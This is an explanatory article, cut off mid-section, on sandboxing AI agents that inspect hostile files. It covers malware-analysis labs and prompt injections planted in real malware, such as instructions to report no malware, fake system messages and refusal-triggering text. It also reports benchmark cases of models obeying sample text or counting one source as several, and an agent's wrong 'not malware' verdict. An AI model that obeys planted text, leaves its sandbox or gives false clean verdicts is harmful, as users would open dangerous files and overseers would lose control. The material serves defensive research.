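# Does a sandbox that an AI agent runs itself protect it when it inspects hostile content?

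## What does it mean for an agent to run its own sandbox?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a file editor or a web browser. People now give agents work that exposes them to hostile material, such as opening suspicious files, analysing malware, reading documents from strangers and connecting to servers that an attacker may control. The usual precaution is a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. Malware analysts have relied on sandboxes for years, but agents complicate their use because the agent, or the software around it, often starts the sandbox and sets its limits.

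For example, a user might receive an email from an unfamiliar supplier, save the attached invoice to a laptop, and ask an agent on that laptop whether the file is safe to open. The invoice is the artifact, the thing under inspection. An artifact could also be a program, a code repository or a server.

### From the disk to the model

The invoice does nothing while it sits on the disk. The model cannot open it directly, since a language model only takes in text or images and produces more text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does the rest by running the model's tool calls and returning the results. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this process. The harness builds a list of messages, which begins with general instructions and the user's question, and sends it to the model. The model answers with a tool call,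 a structured piece of text that names a tool and its arguments. Here, that might be a request to extract the invoice's text. The harness parses the request, runs the tool, appends the output to the list and sends the longer list back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps.

The invoice can do harm at two points in this loop. The first is when a tool opens the file. The attacker's code can run if the file triggers a bug in the tool, or if the agent decides to run something it found inside. The second is when the agent adds the tool's output to the message list, which serves as the model's context. This puts the attacker's words in the same list as the user's. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents and found that all of them mixed trusted and untrusted data in this way. A prompt injection is text that someone places in such content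 so that the model treats it as an instruction. It needs no software bug and no running code.

A sandbox can restrict the program that opens a file, but it does very little about the model reading the contents. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, states that isolation does not change what the harness sends to the model, so the files Claude reads go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox. A sandbox around shell commands also doesn't cover Claude Code's built-in file reader, because the reader runs inside the harness's own process, while shell commands run as separate programs that a sandbox can enclose. Whether the invoice is opened inside the sandbox can therefore depend on which tool the model picks.

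Sandboxes also differ in how they are separated from the host computer. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, through which every program opens files and network connections. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, separated from the host by a layer called the hypervisor. Reaching the host from inside either one is called an escape. Egress control adds rules on what may leave a sandbox and where it may go. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, for instance, advises developers to allow outbound traffic only to approved endpoints. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why file and network access should be limited together. A hijacked agent can send away any private keys it can read unless its network access is limited, and it can get out of the sandbox and regain that access unless its file access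 is limited too.

### Three questions about control

The rules that say what a sandbox allows are its policy. Three questions settle how much control over a sandbox the agent has:

- Who writes the policy? If the agent can edit the list of folders and internet addresses that a program may reach, a misled agent can lengthen it.
- Who starts the enforcement? Rules have no effect until some program applies them, and anything that runs before that moment, or outside that program's view, runs free.
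- Who can grant exceptions? Ordinary work keeps colliding with sandbox limits, so many designs include a way to run a single command outside, and somebody or some program has to decide when.

A sandbox is self-run if the agent or its harness can influence the answer to any of the three questions. Isolation is externally enforced if neither can change the system that sets and maintains it. Most products fall between these extremes, and four arrangements cover most of the range.

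In the loosest sense, an agent runs its own sandbox when it has an ordinary shell with the user's own rights and uses a container because it decides to or the user suggests it. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* describes a case from March 2026. An engineer suspected that an attacker had poisoned LiteLLM, a widely used Python package, and asked Claude Code to download a fresh copy inside a container without running it. The agent did so and confirmed that the malicious file was there. The precaution worked, but the container's isolation depended on the agent's own commands, and the agent kept its normal shell on the laptop throughout, so nothing would have stopped it from downloading the package there.

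A harness can take that choice away from the model by automatically running each command in a sandbox. Claude Code has such a sandbox, but it is off by default, and the agent can ask to retry a blocked command outside it. The user or an administrator sets the policy, and the harness applies it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* identifies the design's weak point as the privileged process outside the sandbox that decides each time whether to enforce it, because a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

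The whole agent can instead run inside a boundary that someone else has set. Anthropic first built Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, this way. Model calls, tool calls and code all ran from inside a virtual machine. The virtual machine had access to only two of the host's folders, one selected by the user and one holding the agent's settings. Credentials stayed outside, in the host's keychain. Nothing outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant exceptions, so an injected prompt could not obtain one through persuasion.

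The last arrangement splits the agent, running only the code on a separate, usually remote, machine. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* calls the two parts the harness, which keeps the agent loop, approvals and records, and compute, which handles files and commands. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* justifies the split by saying that developers should expect prompt injection and attempts at data theft, and should therefore keep credentials away from model-written code. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the same division in a hosted service.

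| Arrangement | Who writes the policy | Who starts the enforcement | Who can grant exceptions |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The model chooses a sandbox | The model, in the commands it composes | The model | The model, by leaving the sandbox out next time |
| The harness wraps each command | The user or an administrator, in settings the harness reads | The harness, for every command | The harness, after an approval or under a standing rule |
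| The whole agent runs inside a boundary | Whoever configured the boundary | The host, before the agent starts | Nobody inside the boundary |
| Only the code runs in a remote machine | The application's developer or the hosting provider | The harness or the provider | Whoever controls the remote machine's settings |

The split arrangement is the hardest to classify. If the harness can request a remote machine with wider network access whenever the model asks for one, the sandbox is self-run, even though the machine is remote. If a provider fixes the settings, the sandbox is externally enforced, but only for the code that runs inside it. That limit later came to matter in Cowork. When the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product failed, so Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and left only code execution inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual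 machine still limits the files and network that the code can reach. That seems right for hostile code in the invoice. But the loop that reads the invoice's text and decides what to do next now runs on the host, where the harm a misled model can do depends on which other tools the harness offers it.

### Self-run does not mean unenforced

An agent normally cannot turn off a sandbox that already restricts its own process, even if the agent started it. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes a Linux feature that lets any process, even one without administrator rights, restrict itself. The process gives the kernel a list of the kinds of access to block and the exceptions to allow, and the kernel then checks the process's file and network requests against that list. Every child process inherits the limits. The process can add further limits, and an action must then pass every layer, but the kernel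 accepts no request to remove a limit.

Suppose the harness launches a program to open the invoice and has it restrict itself before it reads the file. If the invoice contains an attack on that program, the attacker's code runs under the same limits and has no ordinary way to lift them. The limits hold even though the agent's own software requested them, because the kernel enforces them.

A process keeps access to files it opened before the restriction took effect. Older kernels support fewer kinds of limit, and Salaün encourages developers to apply whichever ones the running kernel supports, so a program written to limit network access can end up running without that limit on an older kernel. Programmers need to account for both issues, but neither undermines the mechanism.

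The kernel restricts the program that opened the invoice, but it doesn't force the harness to sandbox the next command or to apply the same policy if it does. The harness itself is usually unrestricted, and it acts on the model's output. Doubts about a self-run sandbox are therefore mostly about whether the rules were strict to begin with, whether every tool that touches the artifact runs under them, and who can exempt a command.

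### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a test for this situation for more than fifty years. The US Air Force asked a panel how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's findings. The panel worried less about outside intruders than about a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run their own programs. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what an "external authority" has permitted. Anderson required that the monitor be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough for complete analysis and testing, which *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) equates with being capable of proof.

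Agents closely match this pattern, and Pirch and colleagues make the comparison explicitly. They treat the model as the untrusted user, because an attacker can persuade it to do almost anything, and the harness as the kernel, which must enforce its policy whatever the model does. Many current agents do poorly by this standard. In the kind of open-source agent they studied, the model's interface, tools, memory and file access often share one level of trust, and the security policy may consist of written instructions to the model, which later text can override.

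Anderson gives the example of a Honeywell computer of the period, whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the system failed the requirement of constant invocation. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

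An agent whose shell commands run in a sandbox while its file reader runs outside has the same structure. Anderson concluded that if the check does not apply to some program, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamper-proof and verifiable. In the invoice example, an ordinary document reader becomes a security component, and few such readers could meet those requirements. Pirch and colleagues found a comparable gap in IronClaw, an agent designed with security in mind. It confines tools that it calls directly, but not those it reaches through an MCP server, a common type of connector between agents and outside services.

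Smallness is the requirement that practically no everyday system meets. A container depends on the host's whole kernel, which today is much larger than the one Anderson rejected for its size, and kernel flaws are one source of container escapes. Anderson's second volume mentions virtual machines as another way to control execution, but says they may restrict the sharing of data and programs too much for some purposes. That is hardly a drawback for inspecting one invoice, because the inspection should share as little as possible with the rest of the laptop.

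### Four outcomes to prevent

Hostile content can cause four different bad outcomes, and a sandbox affects each differently, so whether the agent is protected depends on the outcome.

Host compromise means that hostile code gains access to the machine outside the sandbox. Sandboxes exist to prevent this, and even one that the agent runs itself can help a great deal. If the program that opens the invoice runs under kernel limits, the attacker must either escape the sandbox or use a tool that the limits do not cover.

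In an agent takeover, the artifact's author directs the agent instead of the user. Sandboxing the file reader does not prevent this, because the agent must still read the artifact's content to judge it. Training models to resist injected instructions helps but does not stop every attack. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts on one benchmark, and in 5–6% of cases when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. A sandbox limits what the agent can do after an attack succeeds. Letting the agent run its own sandbox is riskiest at this point, because an agent under an attacker's direction can ask for an exception, loosen a setting or choose an unsandboxed tool, and the takeover can then lead to a host compromise. If the whole agent runs inside a boundary it cannot change, the attacker must also find a way to escape that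 boundary to compromise the host.

A data leak, in which private data reaches the artifact's author, requires data that the agent or the hostile code can read and a way to send it out. A sandbox can remove either. A sandbox that holds only the invoice has little to leak, whatever its network rules. If it also holds other files, preventing a leak depends entirely on egress control, and data can still leak through an approved destination even when every part of the sandbox works as designed.

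A sandbox does almost nothing to prevent a false verdict, in which the agent wrongly reports what the artifact is or does. The agent can make this mistake even without being deceived. Before the LiteLLM engineer asked for a container, Claude Code had examined traces of the attack and said they were not malware. It blamed a runaway loop, possibly in its own tooling. The engineer kept pressing, and the agent identified the malicious package 27 minutes into the investigation, according to FutureSearch's timeline. A user who believes a wrong "safe" verdict will then open the invoice directly on the laptop, outside any sandbox the agent used.

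## How is malware examined safely, and what changes when an agent does it?

Malware analysts were examining files like the suspicious invoice long before agents existed. They use two basic methods. Static analysis means examining a program without running it, and dynamic analysis means running it in a controlled place and watching what it does. According to *Malware and Attack Technologies* (2021), part of the cybersecurity reference work CyBOK, an analyst usually identifies the file's format, reads the file, then runs it, and may repeat the last two steps.

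Much malware arrives as machine code, so analysts need tools to read it. A disassembler turns machine code into a list of processor instructions, and a decompiler reconstructs something closer to the original source code. Reading the code can cover parts of a program that rarely run, but it can also suggest behaviour that never happens, because much of what a program does depends on data it receives only while running. Malware authors often pack the harmful code, which means they compress and encrypt it so that it stays unreadable until the program unpacks it in memory.

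Running the sample gets around packing, since the code has to unpack itself before it can do anything. The method also works much the same way on programs, scripts and document macros, but the analyst sees only what the sample did during that run. CyBOK recommends recording the behaviour from a layer below the sample, where the sample cannot alter the record. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof rests on the same idea.

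### The usual laboratory

*Building artifact handling and analysis environment* (Palkmets, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2014) describes a small laboratory for training incident responders at the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The laboratory has two virtual machines. Samples run on the Windows machine, whose only network connection is to the Linux machine, which acts as a gateway.

The Windows machine is disposable. Before running the first sample, the analyst saves a snapshot, a complete copy of the machine's state, and restores it after each test. This removes whatever the sample installed and ensures that every test starts from the same state, so the analyst can repeat a run or compare two samples fairly.

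The gateway normally blocks all traffic from the Windows machine to the internet and redirects it to a simulator that imitates internet services. Blocking the traffic protects other people. In CyBOK's example, a sample takes part in flooding a website with traffic, and a laboratory with an open connection would contribute to the attack. Analysts use a simulator rather than simply cutting the connection because many samples do little until they have contacted a server for commands or for the rest of their code. For the same reason, some analysts let selected traffic through, but a sample that reaches its author's server reveals that somebody is running it. Palkmets and colleagues advise hiding the laboratory's identity behind an anonymising network in those cases.

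The laboratory should hold no real passwords, keys or personal files, because a sample can read whatever it finds there. Skynet, a sample from 2025, tried to read the user's private key for logging in to other machines, according to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025).

Files also need a controlled way in and out. Palkmets and colleagues use a file-transfer service between the two machines and recommend keeping stored samples encrypted, so that nobody can run one by accident. Shared folders and a shared clipboard are more convenient, but they connect the laboratory to the host. The documentation for REMnux, a free Linux toolkit for malware analysis, warns that they increase the risk to the host, but adds that many analysts accept this. Course slides from the University of the Pacific (2022) tell students not to use shared folders at all. They say malware is most likely to escape through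 human error, for instance when someone with many windows open runs the sample on the wrong machine. They suggest giving the malware machine a fuchsia background so that it stands out. A coloured background won't help an agent, which can make the same mistake if it has one shell in the laboratory and another on the laptop.

The European guide has students turn off the Windows machine's firewall, its administrator prompts and one of its memory protections so that the sample can run freely. Safety therefore depends on the virtual machine's boundary and on the gateway. The sample cannot change the gateway's rules unless it first breaks into the gateway or escapes the virtual machine. This is what we earlier called externally enforced isolation, and it was standard advice well before anyone applied the idea to agents.

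### When reading a file is enough

CyBOK calls pure static analysis the safest approach. It avoids the risk of running the sample's code, but a file can still exploit a bug in the tool that reads it.

Even looking for text in a file can expose an analyst's machine to attack. A well-known example is strings, a small Linux tool that prints the readable text inside a file. Analysts often ran it on files from the internet because they assumed that it only looked for printable characters. Zalewski (2014), in *vulnerabilities in libbfd (CVE-2014-beats-me)*, pointed out that the common GNU version also passed the file to libbfd, a shared library that interprets dozens of program formats, to extract text from particular parts of the file. Zalewski tested libbfd with a fuzzer, a program that feeds software malformed input until something breaks, and quickly found memory errors that an attacker could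 probably exploit with a crafted file.

The reported case was fixed within days, but Clifton (2014), a maintainer of the tools, acknowledged in a reply under the same title that the library had other vulnerabilities. The developers later changed how strings behaves. Fernandez (2024), in *Just a reminder to never run ldd or strings on untrusted binaries*, noted the change and extended the caution to objdump and readelf, two other common inspection tools. He was replying to a warning that ldd, which lists the libraries a program needs, can in some circumstances run the program.

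An agent with a shell is likely to use these tools first, and it can run many of them quickly. The REMnux toolkit now includes a server through which agents can call its tools. Zeltser's *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux* reports that a single request at the standard setting runs about 16 tools on a Windows program. This makes the inspection more thorough, but it also gives a malicious file up to 16 chances to trigger a bug.

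Antivirus software had a more serious version of the problem. In May 2017, Microsoft disclosed a memory-corruption flaw, CVE-2017-0290, in its Malware Protection Engine, which scans files for Windows Defender and several other products (Microsoft, 2017). An attacker could take control of a computer by getting the engine to scan a crafted file. The engine ran under LocalSystem, one of the most powerful accounts in Windows. With real-time protection on, it scanned new files automatically, so the user did not need to run anything. CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* (2017) dates the discovery, by Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich of Google's Project Zero, to 6 May. Microsoft released an emergency update two days later. When it published the advisory, it knew of no attacks that had used the flaw.

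### How Defender isolated itself

The engine needed high privileges to inspect the whole system, and it contained a lot of code for interpreting untrusted files. *Windows Defender's Sandbox* (Stevens, 2018) explains that this is a bad combination because more code means more bugs, and an attacker who exploits a bug in a privileged process gains that process's privileges.

In October 2018, Microsoft announced that Defender could divide its work between two processes. The riskiest tasks, such as scanning untrusted input and unpacking archives, moved to a sandboxed process with few privileges. A privileged process kept the tasks that needed full access to the system. The sandboxed process requests pieces of a file as it needs them. It can read the malware signatures but not change them, and it cannot start a scan itself. Disinfection, which rewrites an infected file to restore its original content,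 stayed in the privileged process. Microsoft was concerned that an attacker who had taken over the scanning process could otherwise use disinfection to alter files.

Defender's sandbox is self-run in the sense used here, because Defender's own software starts it. According to Microsoft's current documentation, an administrator can also turn it off with a system setting, which moves scanning back into the privileged process. The design is still a large improvement, because the code that touches the hostile file runs with few privileges and cannot change how it is sandboxed. An attacker who exploited a bug like the one from 2017 would now also need a way out of the sandbox to take over the computer.

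An agent's harness can copy this by opening the invoice in a restricted process, but the copy will be weaker in one respect, because a model decides what to do with the results from the sandbox. The privileged half of Defender is conventional software that handles those results in ways its programmers fixed in advance. Neither design guarantees a correct verdict, since an attacker who controls the scanning process could presumably make it report a malicious file as clean.

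### Why silence is weak evidence

In sandbox evasion, a sample looks for signs of an analysis environment and does nothing harmful if it finds them. CyBOK sorts these signs into four groups: timing or processor behaviour typical of virtual machines, the names and settings of simulated hardware, the presence of monitoring programs, and the absence of a real user, as shown by a lack of browsing history, recent files or mouse movement. It reports that a very large share of modern malware detects virtual machines or emulators and then withholds its harmful behaviour. Other samples wait for a trigger, such as a certain date or file, so they can stay inactive in a laboratory even if they don't detect it.

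A simple calculation shows how much a quiet run is worth. Suppose that half of all samples are malicious, that 40% of the malicious ones stay quiet when watched, and that benign ones always stay quiet. The numbers are invented, and real benign programs are less obliging. Out of 1,000 samples, the results would be:

| | Malicious | Benign | Total |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Quiet when watched | 200 | 500 | 700 |
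| Visibly harmful | 300 | 0 | 300 |

Of the 700 quiet samples, 200 are malicious, so a quiet sample has about a 29% chance of being malicious. The quiet run is evidence of safety, since it lowers the probability from 50%, but few people would open an invoice with that much risk. The result also depends heavily on what share of all samples is malicious. If only 10% were, a quiet sample would be malicious about 4% of the time.

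Running the same test again may add little, because a sample that detected the virtual machine the first time will probably detect it again. If each malicious sample instead had an independent 40% chance of staying quiet on each run, a second quiet run would lower the chance that the sample is malicious from 29% to about 14%. Changing the test is more useful. Analysts can save the sample's state whenever it checks a condition, then go back and force it down the other path. They can also use a physical computer, which is much harder for a sample to recognise as a test environment, but it records less of what the sample does and takes longer to restore. The environments that give the most detailed view, such as full emulators, are among the easiest to detect.

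This can lead an agent to a false verdict even when every part of its sandbox works. If the agent runs the invoice for a minute and sees nothing, the user may open the file on a laptop with a browsing history, personal files and a moving mouse. Malware that waits for these signs of a real user could then act. *MARS* (Choi, 2026), a test of language models on malware, guards against this mistake. Selected samples ran for 60 seconds in a restored virtual machine with a simulated network, and the models' instructions forbade treating missing evidence as proof that a behaviour was absent.

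### Agents that analyse malware

Most agents in this field read code without running it. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026), a review of the research, found that they usually work from code decompiled by Ghidra or IDA Pro, two standard reverse-engineering programs. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) covers only two papers on malware analysis and detection, one of which describes a system that combines static analysis, sandbox runs and threat intelligence. Practitioners have also connected general-purpose models directly to their disassemblers. Check Point Research noted in 2025 that some of these setups let the model run shell commands.

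Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025) describes a prototype agent that decides by itself whether a program is malicious. Automated tools first identify the file's type and structure. Other tools, including Ghidra, then map the order in which parts of the program can run. The agent's model examines the important functions one at a time, calling further tools as needed, and adds each finding to a log that a person can check. A separate tool compares the claims in the final report with that log.

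Microsoft reported Project Ire's precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious files that it flags) in two tests. On a public collection of Windows drivers, precision was 0.98 and recall was 0.83. The second, harder test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems could not classify, all created after the models' training data ended. Precision was 0.89 but recall was only 0.26, and the system wrongly flagged 4% of benign files. The post, which Microsoft revised in March 2026, has no newer figures.

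Project Ire's results are good when it flags a file and poor when it does not. The three figures from the harder test imply that somewhat more than half of all the files were malicious, and that roughly half of the files the system did not flag were malicious too. A "benign" verdict in that test was therefore weak evidence that a file was safe, even though the system flagged few harmless files. Microsoft can use a tool like this to catch extra malware and leave the rest to its experts, but a user who asks an agent about one invoice mostly wants to rely on a verdict that the file is safe.

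Choi tested six models on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs and found that all six were more accurate when they gave the verdict directly than when they listed claims about what the program could do and a fixed formula scored those claims. The difference ranged from 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. The formula made the decision easier to inspect and to recalculate later, but in this form it gave no protection against false verdicts.

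### Where the agent sits

A human analyst works outside the isolated laboratory that holds the malware. The analyst may misunderstand the sample's text when reading it on a screen, but the text cannot control the analyst's keyboard. An agent reads that text alongside its instructions and may also control the tools, so text it mistakes for an instruction could affect how it uses them. The laboratory's isolation is designed to block code and network traffic, but it has to let the text through for the agent to read it.

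This makes it harder to decide where the agent should run. The documentation for REMnux describes two main options:

- **Inside the laboratory.** If an injected instruction takes over the agent, the damage starts in a machine that the analyst can throw away. But unless the model itself runs locally, the laboratory needs an internet connection to reach the model's provider, and usually a real access key as well. That weakens two of the standard precautions, although the analyst can restrict the connection to the provider alone.
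- **On the analyst's own computer, sending commands into the laboratory.** The laboratory can then stay offline. But the output of every tool comes back to an agent that may also have a shell and the user's files within reach. REMnux puts the chance that malicious output will influence the agent as small, and names isolation and the analyst's own judgement as the main defences.

With either option, the file stays in the laboratory, but a remote model's provider still receives text extracted from it, as Portland State University's *Using the REMnux MCP Server with Claude Code* explains to students. Zeltser, who created REMnux, warns that samples can contain sensitive information about victims. He also advises analysts to treat an agent's conclusions as hypotheses to verify.

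Zeltser's laboratory design uses two virtual machines on a private network, with a single approved route out. In *Articles on REMnux*, he says the two most important decisions in such a design are where the agent runs and what it is allowed to reach.

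## Can a file mislead the agent without being run?

A file can mislead an agent that only reads it, because the file's author chose the text and the model can mistake that text for an instruction, for evidence or for an innocent explanation. Researchers have produced all of these mistakes in laboratory tests. Malware authors have tried to cause them in practice, but there is little public evidence that they have succeeded against an agent anyone relied on.

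### Messages addressed to the analyst

The first publicly documented example is Skynet, the sample mentioned earlier that tried to read a user's private key. In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. Check Point Research found instructions in the code for any AI model reading it to disregard its existing instructions and report that it had detected no malware. When the company gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, both models continued the analysis without following the embedded instructions.

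Skynet looks like an experiment. The program sets up resources it never uses and prints the data it collects instead of sending it anywhere. It also runs a series of ordinary checks for virtual machines. Check Point Research could only guess why the program's author had included the passage. The company expected more attempts of this kind, because the spread of sandboxes had already led malware authors to develop hundreds of ways to evade them.

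SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt. Gaslight is a backdoor for Apple computers that can steal browser data and saved passwords, and SentinelLABS links it with high confidence to activity aligned with North Korea. The file contains 38 fake system messages, totaling 3.5 KB, that report expired tokens, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated failures. Their formatting imitates the markers that a harness might put around untrusted data, and formatting is almost all that distinguishes the harness's text from the file's in the shared message list. The apparent aim is to make a model's session appear to be failing, so that the model abandons the analysis or cuts it short.

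SentinelLABS studied Gaslight without running it and reported no test of the messages on any model, so the case shows what the author wanted but not whether the messages work.

Other attempts target the safety filters around a model. Shai-Hulud is a long-running malware campaign that hides in public software packages. One wave, Hades, reached 19 Python packages in June 2026, according to Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026). Endor Labs found that one Hades file of more than five megabytes opens with 99 lines of text in a code comment, which has no effect when the program runs. Zscaler, citing another security company, describes an instruction to certify the package as clean. By contrast, *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes text about nuclear and biological weapons that could make a model refuse to continue. The two tactics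 could work together, since either a clean verdict or a refusal might get the package through.

Similar reports followed. In August, Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, reported that Russian hackers had put a fake request about nuclear weapons in a malicious script to provoke an AI refusal. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a code comment with the same purpose. By October, Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, was using the term "AI-analysis evasion" for malware authors' attempts to obstruct AI analysis.

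### Has it worked on anyone?

*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) provides the best evidence from a real sample. Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave several models a Shai-Hulud malware file that opened with text resembling material a model should refuse to discuss, testing each model in the ways people normally use it. Claude refused in every setup, including Claude Code. Gemini caught the malware when used as a chatbot but refused when used through its API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the malicious code and the planted text.

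Cohen attributes the refusals to guardrails, which are safety filters outside the model that can cut off its answer. In the blocked cases, the model had already begun to describe the suspicious code when the filter removed its answer. The planted text kept the correct answer from reaching the user, but it did not deceive the model about the file.

A refusal does little harm if the user sees it and looks for another way to check the file. But if the surrounding software treats "no answer" as "nothing found", it wrongly clears the file. Cohen did not test any company's working pipeline for this mistake, and noted that the results would change as vendors adjusted their filters. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that a user gave a Hades file to Anthropic's Fable model and the chat paused, but calls this unscientific.

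Attackers could once trigger a refusal more simply, with a test string that Anthropic had published so that developers could check how their software handled refusals. SentinelLABS reports that leaked Shai-Hulud code included such a string to keep Claude Code from analysing it. According to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, anyone who could place the string in text that Claude read could stop it from responding, but Anthropic had patched this by May 2026.

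Planted text has therefore worked on real products in tests, but none of these reports documents it stopping or fooling an agent that a company or user depended on. That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers write about samples that somebody caught. If planted text succeeded, the agent would usually mark the file as clean or skip it, and nobody would have much reason to look at it again. An investigator might discover the mistake after the malware did damage, but only if the agent's records still existed.

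### How RARE-Bench tests for it

Real samples also make poor experiments, because there is usually no copy without the planted text to compare them with. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, July 2026) describes RARE-Bench, a benchmark that solves this by building its own samples. Santos-Grueiro wrote small, harmless programs and compiled each in several versions. The clean version is the baseline. An adversarial version has misleading content in its text, names or other data, and a control version has harmless content added in a similar way. Automated checks confirm that the versions do the same things on a fixed set of inputs. If a model's conclusions change for the adversarial version but not for the control, the misleading content is the likely cause.

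The benchmark assumes that the analysis tools work correctly and extract exactly what is in the program. Things go wrong afterwards, when the model or its harness gives the extracted content a role it should not have. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes three such failures:

- **Obeying the sample.** The agent treats text from the program as if it came from the user or the harness.
- **Counting one source as several.** Different tools display the same piece of content, and the agent takes this as independent confirmation.
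- **Storing a guess as fact.** The agent saves an unconfirmed idea in its notes and later reads it back as an established finding.

RARE-Guard, the accompanying defence, is a set of checks that ordinary software runs outside the model. The main experiment tested two of its defences on 20 new programs with two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, giving 40 cases per condition. Santos-Grueiro fixed the programs, the planted targets and the rules before collecting any answers.

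### Obeying the sample

When text from the program was mixed freely into the prompt, the models proposed a planted unsafe action in 35 of 40 adversarial cases and in none of the 40 clean ones. Santos-Grueiro then labelled the program's content as data and kept it apart from the analyst's instructions, a precaution that Cohen and many others recommend. The models proposed the unsafe action less often, but still did so in 15 of 40 cases.

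The next defence assumes that some proposals of this kind will always get through. The model cannot run a tool directly, so it submits a structured request that names the tool, the arguments, the purpose and the supporting evidence. A separate program checks the request against a list of permitted tools, limits on their arguments and resource use, and the permissions the analyst has granted. Text from the sample can influence what the model requests, but the program gives that text no weight when deciding whether to allow it. This check denied all 15 unsafe requests and authorised all 40 matching requests that really came from the analyst.

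The check could run inside an agent's own harness, so it is not externally enforced isolation. It worked in this test because the model could not change it. It also did not improve the analysis. Only 8 of the 40 cases with a legitimate request met the study's standard for a successful task, even though the software authorised the right action every time.

### One source, counted three times

An agent can refuse every instruction in a file and still misjudge the evidence. Suppose the invoice contains the name of a reputable accounting program. One tool finds the name in the document's properties, another lists it among the readable text, and a third repeats it in a summary. The three results agree, but they all come from one line that the invoice's author could have typed.

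Suppose the name is three times as likely to appear in a harmless invoice as in a malicious one, and the agent starts from even odds. Seeing the name once raises the probability that the invoice is harmless to 75%. Three independent clues of the same strength would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability to about 96%. An agent that counts the name three times will therefore reach about 96% with evidence that supports only 75%. Even 75% is too high if attackers have learned that the name reassures people, because they can easily copy it.

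Santos-Grueiro tested two checks against this failure on the same draft reports. The simpler check required enough evidence of the right kind for each claim, but counted every tool result separately. It validated false claims in 23 of 40 cases. The stricter check first grouped results from the same place in the program, then applied the same rule. It validated none of the false claims and kept all 40 true ones.

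A further test confirmed that the grouping made the difference. When Santos-Grueiro removed the record of each result's source, the stricter check made the same decisions as the simpler one in all 384 cases. A harness that combines every tool's output into one long text loses this record, and a later check cannot reliably reconstruct it.

The effect was larger with real analysis tools. Santos-Grueiro ran Ghidra, r2pipe and angr on 16 more programs. When the models saw only one tool's output at a time, which the study tried on half of the programs, the simpler check never validated the false claim. When they saw all three outputs together, it validated the claim in 32 of 32 cases. The stricter check again reduced this to zero and kept all 32 supported claims. In half of the cases, the results came from different places in the program but had a common origin, so the software had to trace how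 each was derived.

This complicates the standard advice to examine a file with many tools. Running more tools reveals more about the file, but it also shows the agent the file author's text more often. When an agent runs many tools in one request, as the REMnux server allows, nothing built in prompts it to notice that several of them are displaying the same string.

In all 32 cases, the model's free-text summary repeated the false claim even though the stricter check had rejected it as unsupported. A user who read only the summary would therefore get the wrong answer. Santos-Grueiro fixed this by having software write the final report from the checked claims alone.

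### Guesses in the notes, and the limits of the test

There is less evidence on stored guesses. In 8 of 16 cases, the models asked to save an unconfirmed idea as a validated finding. The claim check downgraded all eight, and the software stored them as hypotheses. When the models later read their notes without any new evidence, none tried to upgrade a hypothesis, so the experiment did not test the defence against that mistake. It showed that the labels survived storage, but not whether they remain reliable when an agent reuses its notes over weeks.

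RARE-Bench has other limits. It used synthetic, harmless programs, ran its main experiments on only two models, and did not test an open-ended agent that plans its own work and chooses freely among tools. The grouping covers only the connections that the software has recorded, so results in separate groups are not necessarily independent. With real tools, both checks still validated the false claim in 6 of 32 cases even for clean programs.

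The attacks' success rate varied widely with the setup. In an earlier exploratory study with 30 programs and four models, the planted content had its intended effect in only 38 of 480 unprotected adversarial cases. In a later test of tool use, the planted text reached the models in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the unsafe action. The result of 35 in 40 shows how badly an unprotected system can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often real systems do.

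### Decoys in decompiled code

Two May 2026 studies from the US Naval Postgraduate School tested attacks on agents that use Ghidra. In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026) hid text in four small, harmless programs. The text imitated a record of the agent's earlier work and presented the code of a different program as the correct result. The researchers chose the wording through an automated search using Qwen3-8B, a small model they could run themselves.

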